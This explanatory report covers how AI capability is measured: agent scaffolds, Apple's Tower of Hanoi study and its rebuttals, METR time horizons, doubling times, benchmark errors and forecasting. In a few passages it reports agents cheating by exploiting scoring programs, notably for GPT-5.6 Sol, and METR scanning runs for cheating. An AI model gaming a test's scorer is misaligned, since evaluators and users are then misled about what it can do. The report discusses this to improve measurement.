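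Two models are a small sample, and a test this noisy could miss a moderate advantage. The set-up may also have put the products at a disadvantage, because people mostly use them interactively and METR ran them without a user. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended by offering to do more, though no one was there to reply. METR's tester thought that minor changes might bring moderate gains but doubted that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex would even double the time horizon. Gringras and Salahshoor, by contrast, cite METR work from 2024 in which better elicitation on some agentic tasks mattered much more than a newer model version. Elicitation includes more than the choice of scaffold, so both findings can be right.

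*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found a similar pattern on two models. Each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. But some harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others, which would matter a good deal to a buyer, though not to someone asking what the model can do.

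Gundlach and colleagues found bigger effects on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for 18 models in several scaffolds. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch would be worth two years of progress. On the GAIA benchmark, though, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one made some models better and others worse, so the ranking of models depended on the scaffold. After controlling for price and benchmark, they found that the scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the model did.

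That last finding depends heavily on which models and scaffolds Gundlach and colleagues compared. All the models were frontier models, and most comparisons used a single general scaffold as the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that a weaker baseline would have made the other scaffolds look even better. Claude produced and reviewed the analysis under their direction, and they call it a first pass.

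Scaffolds may matter most when the worse one lacks something the task requires, which would explain both the large and small effects. An agent that has to discover a game's rules needs to remember its earlier moves, but METR's four scaffolds all let a model act, see the result and try again. Switching between competent scaffolds usually changes cost more than success, so a reader who sees a model fail in an unfamiliar scaffold should ask what the model couldn't do in it.

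Before modern agents existed, Davidson and colleagues (2023, summarised by Gundlach and colleagues) studied ways to improve a finished model without the expense of retraining it. To compare the gains, they expressed each as the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. Some techniques were worth a 10-fold to 100-fold increase, and LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions, was worth about 10-fold. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since trained models to reason at length and use tools, so part of what a 2023 scaffold supplied is already in the model.

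### Nine reductions multiplied together

Gringras and Salahshoor, whose audit found that most papers test models behind the frontier, also tried to estimate how far poor testing choices could lower a model's score. They started with Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and multiplied it by a fraction for each of nine reductions, such as weaker reasoning, a lower-tier model, a poorer scaffold and no tools. Together the fractions multiply to about 0.12, which gives an estimated score of 9.9%.

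The product looks like a measure of how much bad testing conceals, but four of the nine steps also replaced the model.

| Reduction | Fraction kept | Change of model in the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4 |
| Tier | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scaffold | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

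Together these four steps reduce the score to about 0.29 of its previous value and replace a 2026 model with one from 2024. An unknown part of that drop comes from progress between generations, which better testing could not recover from the older model. The other five fractions multiply to about 0.42, which would lower 80.8% to 34%. Those five are estimates based on the nearest public comparisons, not direct measurements. Gringras and Salahshoor disclose all of this and offer the calculation only as an illustration.

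Multiplication also assumes that each fault in a test lowers the score by the same fraction whatever else the tester does, which the ARC-AGI-3 results contradict. With reasoning turned off, Astra scores 56% of its maximum-effort result in the Standard harness but 98% in the Provider Adapter. One good choice can make up for a bad one, so nine modest faults need not add up to a huge one. The figure of 0.12 shouldn't be used to correct a published score.

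### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made arbitrarily large. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The abstract, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, reports "a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities". Many readers took this as proof that such models do not really reason. Willison saw the paper as a more thorough version of the trick questions that people already used to embarrass LLMs.

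Some replies concerned the length of the answer. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, which is 255 for 8 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 16,383 for 14. If each move takes ten tokens, 14 disks require about 164,000. A tester quoted in thezvi's blog post *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* calculated that every model would score zero beyond 13 disks, simply because it could not produce that much text.

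The same tester pointed out that small errors also accumulate. If a model gets each move right with probability $q$, independently of the others, then it gets the whole solution right with probability

$$q^{\,2^n-1}.$$

A model that gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99% of the time has a 73% chance of finishing 5 disks without an error, an 8% chance with 8 disks and almost none with 10. At 99.99% per move, the chance is 97% with 8 disks, 44% with 13 and 4% with 15. A model's performance would therefore appear to collapse as disks are added even if its accuracy per move stayed the same, and a model with a hundredth of the error rate would collapse only a few disks later.

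Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. According to 9to5Mac (2025), he argued that models were already hitting their output limits at the puzzle sizes where Apple saw the collapse, and quoted one as writing, "The pattern continues, but I'll stop here to save tokens." He also noted that Apple's river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of characters had no solution, because the boat was too small, and that Apple had still marked models as failing them. In preliminary experiments, he asked models for a program that generates the Tower of Hanoi moves instead of a full list of the moves, and reported high accuracy at sizes where Apple had found none.

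Lawsen later told The Decoder that the reply was a joke filled with errors and that its popularity alarmed him, so each of its points needs checking. The output limit explains failures at 14 disks, but an answer for 8 disks takes only about 2,550 tokens on the same assumption, so the limit can't by itself explain a collapse there. The objection about the river crossing is correct and can be checked with arithmetic. The experiment with programs shows that a model can know the method and still fail to write out every step. It's weak evidence of reasoning, since the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise, but it does show that someone could use the model to solve the puzzle.

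Output limits don't explain all of the Apple researchers' results. Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* reports that the models reasoned less as puzzles approached the point of collapse, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help. In tests quoted by thezvi, Claude Sonnet stated the method and wrote out a solution without thinking through each move once there were more than about seven disks, and token use across the models peaked at 9 to 11 disks. This is consistent with models stopping early on long, repetitive work, and a model that already knows the algorithm gains little from reading it again.

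Whether giving up counts as a limitation depends on the job. It does if someone needs a model to carry out a thousand steps without tools or mistakes. If they only need the answer, a scaffold that can run code removes the problem, just as a calculator removes the need to multiply nine-digit numbers by hand. Apple's tests measured how well models carry out long procedures without tools, but readers drew conclusions about reasoning in general.

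Later models can also solve larger problems before they fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tools, caught up with conventional planners on a set of planning tests that included Blocksworld, another of Apple's four puzzles. Those tests were not a rerun of Apple's puzzles, and every model will still fail at some size because none can write an answer of unlimited length. But a point of failure that moves so much from one model to the next is poor evidence of a barrier that all such models share.

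### How much a failure proves

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a failed test should lower our confidence. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that a model is capable of the task when set up well, and let $m$ be the chance that a capable model fails this particular test. A model that is not capable always fails. After a failure, the probability that the model is capable is

$$\frac{p\,m}{p\,m+(1-p)}.$$

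If $p=0.5$, the test is crude and a capable model would fail it 60% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model is capable to $0.3/0.8=37.5\%$. If the tester has worked hard and a capable model would fail only 10% of the time, the same failure is much stronger evidence and lowers the probability to $0.05/0.55\approx 9\%$. The extreme case is Apple's impossible river crossings, which every model fails, so $m=1$ and the probability stays at 50%.

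Even competent testers sometimes record correct answers as failures. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, the scoring code initially rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. The tester found the error by reading the transcripts of tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than the usual scaffolds.

Repeating a test helps only if the repeats could fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a capability, and a capable model would still fail each test 60% of the time. If an incapable model always fails, three independent failures lower that chance to about 18%, because $0.6^3=0.216$ and $0.216/1.216\approx 0.18$. If all three runs used a scaffold that erased the model's memory, the second and third failures add almost no evidence. Running GPT-5.6 Sol more often in the original ARC-AGI-3 harness would have measured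 its low score more precisely without showing why it was low.

A clean success is much stronger, because a model that can't do the task will not pass by accident if the task is hard enough. Leaked answers and cheating weaken that. Suppose that an incapable model would pass 10% of the time because the questions were in its training data. A success on the crude test then raises the probability from 50% to

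$$\frac{0.5\times 0.4}{0.5\times 0.4+0.5\times 0.1}=80\%,$$

not to certainty. If leaks let an incapable model pass 40% of the time, as often as a capable one, the success would tell us nothing. This is why METR also had a language model scan its runs for cheating and checked the suspicious ones by hand, a precaution that matters even more when testers use successes to measure a trend.

### Builders' knowledge and short-lived scaffolds

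When a model succeeds in a specialised scaffold, the success may be partly due to the people who built the scaffold. Land tested nine ways of writing out the grids, found that slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones, and tuned his mix of candidates on the 120 public evaluation puzzles. He also told the judge that the test example often introduces a new mechanic, which he had learned about the benchmark and which a model seeing the puzzles for the first time would not know.

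Land answers that the system scored only about 3 points lower on puzzles he had never seen. It also reached 94.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1, whose tasks he had not used in the design. These results are good evidence that he didn't fit the scaffold to particular answers, but weaker evidence that it would work elsewhere, since both benchmarks have the same format and similar rules. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that the specialised scaffolds in their data may be fitted too closely to their benchmarks. Keeping a model's reasoning between steps could help with any long task, so a gain from that setting is better evidence about other work than a gain from choosing the right way to draw a grid.

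Specialised scaffolds also lose their advantage quickly. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman recalls taking first place on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 with 53.6%. Two weeks later an early version of OpenAI's o3 easily beat that score. Land submitted his system in December 2025 and warned in his paper that newer models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. ARC Prize announced his record on February 3, 2026. By February 27 Imbue (2026), an AI company, claimed 95% on ARC-AGI-2 for its own scaffold around Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it called comparable with the best closed models. The same scaffold multiplied the score of the weaker Kimi K2.5 by 2.8. Scaffolds have less room to improve scores as models get better, since a model that already scores above 36% would pass 100% if its score were multiplied by 2.8.

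An expensive scaffolded result can be a useful early sign of what better models will do. In both ARC cases, a scaffold reached a score that better models soon matched or passed. But both cases come from one family of benchmarks, which AI companies were also trying to beat, so they are not enough to show how long the delay usually is. A scaffolded result may not be an early sign if the scaffold succeeded only because its builders supplied the key idea.

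Some models now build part of the scaffold themselves. Astra wrote its own tools for each game when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added others for combat and for predicting where the patrols would move. Gundlach and colleagues consider that future models may no longer need elaborate scaffolds because they will make whatever they need, but expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so. Astra's results give some support to that expectation, since it still gained more than 35 points from a harness that preserved its memory.

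Berman's later work also fits that view. He returned to the top of the ARC-AGI leaderboard with newer models and a new scaffold that refined instructions in English instead of programs in Python. Companies can also train a model inside their own scaffold, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect Anthropic does with Claude Code. They could not show this from their data, but if the practice is common, outside testers will find it harder to choose one scaffold that is fair to every model. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for software tasks, already makes some models in their data perform worse.

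## How is the rate of improvement measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

Measuring a rate of improvement requires scoring old and new models on the same scale. Ordinary benchmarks rarely last long enough for this. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon master a new benchmark and a harder one replaces it, but scores on the two aren't comparable. METR addressed this by rating every task, easy or hard, by how long it takes a person.

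### From human hours to a doubling time

METR introduced the method in March 2025, when Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, combined three sets of tasks that take people between a second and 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works now. METR pays skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If $L$ is the length of a task in human time, the curve gives the chance of success as

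$$P(L)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 H-\log_2 L)}}.$$

$H$ is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when $L=H$. $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of one hour and $\beta=0.7$ would succeed on about 67% of half-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line,

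$$\log_2 H = a + b\,t,$$

with $t$ in years. Adding 1 to $\log_2 H$ doubles the horizon, so $b$ is the number of doublings a year and the doubling time is $12/b$ months. METR also tried straight-line and hyperbolic growth on models released up to March 2025, and exponential growth fitted much better.

The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several well-known models.

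| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 45-fold in 29 months, which is about 5.5 doublings, or one every 5.3 months. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled twice in six months.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer about two hours. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

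### Why the doubling times disagree

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. In August 2025, the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated each year separately and got doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. METR's January 2026 table gave even shorter times. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

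| Reading | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 only | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| AI Security Institute, May 2026 | 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

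The starting date accounts for most of the spread. Doubling times of 196 days and 89 days can both be calculated from the same January table, though the shorter one is based on fewer models. A reader who sees only "METR's doubling time" could therefore expect a one-hour horizon to grow to either 4 hours or 17 hours in a year.

METR had also changed the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, adding longer ones and dropping some that were flawed. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had rated before, because some of the others were no longer available and some needed major changes to the scaffold. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the old tasks, 3 hours 34 minutes in the January table and about 3 hours by April, though the model had not changed.

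Part of the last change came from a correction on March 3, 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps curves from taking extreme shapes. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. Over two years of growth at 89 days per doubling, losing that much at the end lengthens the doubling time to only about 93 days. The correction therefore explains little of the gap between 89 days and four months, and most of it must come from the choice of period, models and success rate.

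### Half the time or four times in five

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. It is much shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours, while METR's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours.

The ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons depends only on how steep the curve is. With $\beta=0.7$, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler explanation, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need for the task. The success rate would then halve with every extra $H$ of length, and the 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. This is close to the observed ratio, but METR's results for individual tasks don't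 fit the explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a constant risk of failure, it would have had roughly even odds on each task, and six successes in six runs would have been rare. Tasks of similar length evidently differ a great deal in difficulty for a model.

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects the same trend at higher success rates because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. Marcus's criticism is valid against anyone who reads the graph as a measure of dependable work, but it does not affect the doubling time if METR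 is right that the trends match.

The 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate only if the curves of success against task length keep the same steepness. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduces METR's chart with one shared slope for all models, which automatically makes the two horizons grow at the same rate. Real work may not follow this pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

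METR-style curves through those two points, each placed at the middle of its range, give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, which is a doubling every five months. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a rate that would double it in about a year and a half. The calculation is rough, particularly at 80%, because it extends the curves far below the shortest tasks in the two ranges. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. Even so, the same agents can improve quickly by one threshold and slowly by another.

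Naam reaches a similar conclusion from estimates of AI performance on real work at Google and OpenAI. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than projected from METR's chart.

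### Where the tasks run out

Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires some tasks that the model usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those.

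Claude Opus 4.6 was already near the limit of what the tests could measure. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Compared with GPT-5's 3 hours six months earlier, the low end would mean a doubling time of about seven months and the high end about six weeks. Every doubling time in the table above falls within that range. In a message that Lee quotes, David Rein of METR stressed that these estimates are extremely noisy.

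A few task results can change the horizon a lot. Suppose a model succeeds on half of the 16-hour tasks and its curve has $\beta=0.7$. If it succeeded on 80% of them instead, its horizon would rise from 16 hours to about 64. With 31 long tasks, that takes about nine more successes. In May 2026 METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR leaves models with measured time horizons above 16 hours out of its trend line, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows the same rule in its projections. This avoids relying on unreliable measurements but introduces a bias. If two models both have a true horizon of 15 hours, but measurement error puts one at 12 and the other at 20, only the lower result is kept. The line therefore tends to understate recent growth, and the newest models, which matter most to a claim of acceleration, contribute least to it.

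Cheating can affect the estimate even more. An agent may pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The estimate is lower when cheated runs count as failures than when they count as successes. The lowest figure is slightly below the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is more than 20 times that estimate. The lowest and highest figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

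### Test tasks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance, because the tasks are contrived and the human completion times come from a very small and biased group of METR's peers. Much of his case against the tasks comes from METR itself, where Kwa and colleagues listed systematic differences between the tasks and real work. For example, all the tasks have automatic scoring, none involve other agents, and few penalize mistakes.

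METR concedes that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. It reports that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. So it rejects the inference that an AI with an eight-hour time horizon can automate eight-hour jobs.

These objections affect the estimated horizons more than their rate of growth. If METR's recruits took twice as long as a typical expert on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be correct. The rate is wrong only if the proportional error changes with task length. Suppose the recorded time is $c\,L^{k}$ for a task that takes a typical expert time $L$. The constant $c$ doesn't affect the doubling time, but the measured doubling time is the true one divided by $k$. With $k=1.2$, a true doubling time of five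 months would appear as about 4.2. METR has so few timed long tasks that it can't rule out an error of this size.

Some evidence suggests that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that human time tracks difficulty well overall, but with a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. While frontier models' horizons were passing through that range, equal gains in ability may not have produced equal numbers of doublings in the horizon.

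METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the same trend in other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels, though with weaker data. This supports the view that the rate of improvement generalizes across tasks better than the level of capability does, at least among tasks with clear answers.

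METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. The full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A rate of improvement can't be calculated when every result is zero, because models could have made no progress or a good deal of progress below the level at which a design becomes useful.

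### Scores near the ceiling

Most published claims about the rate of improvement use ordinary benchmark scores, which have a floor and a ceiling. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard maths problems, was about 5% in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

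The nearly twentyfold rise in the score does not show that mathematical ability rose twentyfold. When a benchmark's problems are of similar difficulty, steady progress produces almost no gain in the score at first, then a rapid rise, then almost none again. Tier 4 scores will show no further progress, however much better the models get. The two scores also come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The errors would have made progress look slower. A wrong answer key lowers a strong model's score more than a weak one's, because the weak model would have missed the problem anyway.

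SWE-bench Verified has some errors that raise scores and others that lower them. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 software problems, chosen because models often failed them. Epoch's page on the benchmark, which has rated it "Flawed" since September, reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, close to that limit, so faulty tests may partly explain the slow gains of recent models.

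OpenAI's audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. If a model can solve 60% of a benchmark unaided and has memorised the answers to a fifth of it, it scores $0.2+0.8\times0.6=68\%$. An older model with the same ability but no memorised answers would score 60%, so the trend would show eight points of progress that never happened. Memorisation can also help a model pass faulty tests that reject some correct solutions, because those tests still accept the expected one. The audit doesn't establish whether memorisation or faulty tests distort the scores more, so the benchmark's trend could be too steep or too shallow.

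### The choice of axis

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so that no single ceiling stops it. It assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the scores together.

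The best score on this index has risen roughly in a straight line, speeding up once. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that it rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch's later estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

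The straight line on the index and the steep curve on a chart of time horizons in hours show much the same progress. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. At the slower rate before April 2024, about 8 points a year, it would double every seven and a half months. Both figures are close to METR's doubling times for those periods.

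Whether progress is accelerating can therefore depend on the unit. METR estimated time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That increase was larger in hours than all the progress from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, compared with 13 over the earlier period. Hours are the better unit for estimating how much human work a model could take over, but neither unit measures how much more capable the model became.

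Capability may not have a natural unit, and the steps on Epoch's index are equal only because its formula defines them that way. The formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%, and assumes that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Benchmark designers also choose questions that separate current models. If newer benchmarks detected smaller and smaller differences between models, the index could keep rising steadily while progress slowed.

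Taken to its conclusion, this argument would rule out any claim about speed, because some choice of axis always makes progress uniform. For example, if a model's level is defined as the date when the frontier first reached it, the frontier always advances by one year per year. But some findings are the same on every axis, such as the ranking of models and the delays between them. If one company reaches a given level eight months after another, it is eight months behind whichever axis is used. A sudden bend also survives a smooth change of axis, which can turn a straight line into a curve but can't put a corner in it. The 2024 bend therefore can't come from the choice of axis alone. It could still come from the tests, since METR and Epoch both rely on tasks with checkable answers, and developers can train models directly on tasks of that kind. For the same reason, the agreement between the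 two series is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The most disputed recent claim of acceleration is open to the same doubts. On November 5, 2026, METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic. Its main result, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR put the overall range at 1.3 to 3. It warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the gain, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

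The measured rate depends on the choice of models as well as the choice of axis. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate never changed, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, and that the speed-up becomes clear only when the chart includes unreleased models. Naam replies that Anthropic was catching up with the frontier for much of the period, so its rate overstates the field's. Outsiders can do little to settle this, because before the report came out Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

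## How far ahead can a trend be projected?

Even a well-measured rate of improvement describes only the past. Using it as a forecast assumes that it will continue, while the usual alternative assumes that AI will stay at its present level. Neither assumption will be exactly right, and which one comes closer on average depends on how large the typical gain is compared with the noise around it.

### Trend against persistence

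Let $y_t$ be a measured level, such as a score on an index, at step $t$. Suppose that each step adds a constant mean $\mu$ plus some noise that averages zero, has standard deviation $\sigma$ and is independent from step to step. After $\tau$ more steps the level is

$$y_{t+\tau}=y_t+\mu\tau+(n_1+n_2+\dots+n_\tau),$$

where each $n$ is the noise of one step. A bad year lowers the starting point for every later year, so the noise accumulates. The variances of independent amounts add up, which gives the accumulated noise a variance of $\sigma^2\tau$.

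A persistence forecast predicts $y_t$. It misses the whole gain of $\mu\tau$ as well as the noise, and its expected squared error is

$$\mu^2\tau^2+\sigma^2\tau.$$

A trend forecast predicts $y_t+\hat\mu\tau$, where $\hat\mu$ is the average of the last $m$ steps. It misses the same noise, and it also gets the mean slightly wrong. An average of $m$ steps has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$, and projecting it over $\tau$ steps multiplies the mistake by $\tau$. The expected squared error is therefore

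$$\sigma^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The term $\sigma^2\tau$ is the same in both, so the trend forecast is better on average when $\mu^2>\sigma^2/m$, or

$$\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}>\frac{1}{\sqrt m}.$$

With four past steps, the mean gain has to be more than half the size of the noise for the trend to be a better guide than current performance, and with 25 steps it has to be more than a fifth. This condition does not depend on the distance $\tau$, so on these assumptions a trend that is the better guide to next year is also the better guide to the next decade. The trend forecast still becomes less accurate with distance. Once $\tau$ is larger than $m$, the error in the estimated rate adds more to the forecast error than the accumulated noise does. Three years of history are therefore a poor basis for a ten-year forecast, even if the trend does not change.

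Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the formula for the trend's errors and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk. Costs tend to fall by a steady percentage each year, so they used logarithms, which turn such a fall into a straight line. For each technology, they estimated the rate from the five yearly changes before a past year, then forecast costs for the later years in their data. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead to compare with actual costs.

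The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent noise would produce. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so a rate estimated from a few years is less reliable than it looks. Doubling the squared errors raises the dividing line from $1/\sqrt m$ to about $1.4/\sqrt m$. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although they had much less data at those distances. The trend changed suddenly for several technologies, but this did not ruin the method overall.

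The test favours trends more than it first appears to. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, corn and nuclear power. This made sense because they were studying improving technologies, but persistence would have done best on the ones they dropped. On their figures, the price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year with noise of 15%, so three past changes would be enough to favour the trend over persistence. The price of crude oil changed by about 1% a year with noise of 7%, so it would take about 49 past changes. They also judged each technology on its whole history, so one that improved for a while and then stalled was more likely to be dropped. A reader of AI scores in 2026 can't apply that filter because it depends on future data.

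Knowing a cause of progress may make forecasts only slightly more accurate. Under Wright's law, for example, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so a forecaster can predict costs from production instead of the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two kinds of forecast on past technologies. Wright's law was only slightly better, and in the vast majority of cases both forecasts missed in the same direction by a similar amount. Forecasts of AI based on growth in computing power may likewise make the same errors as forecasts based on dates, since computing power has itself grown steadily.

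### Three forecasts of Epoch's index

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 125.8 in March 2023, 126.9 in March 2024, 142.7 in March 2025 and 157.9 in March 2026. The yearly gains of 1.1, 15.8 and 15.2 points have a mean of 10.7 and a standard deviation of about 8.3. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is 1.29, well above the dividing line of 0.58 for three steps. Noise in such a small sample tends to inflate the ratio, but the index is still above the line when it is raised to about 0.82 to allow for this.

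The same method can be applied at each earlier date, using only the scores available then. The last row uses half a year's gain and the score of 167 that Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| Forecast made in | For | Persistence | Trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | March 2025 | 126.9 | 128.0 | 142.7 |
| March 2025 | March 2026 | 142.7 | 151.2 | 157.9 |
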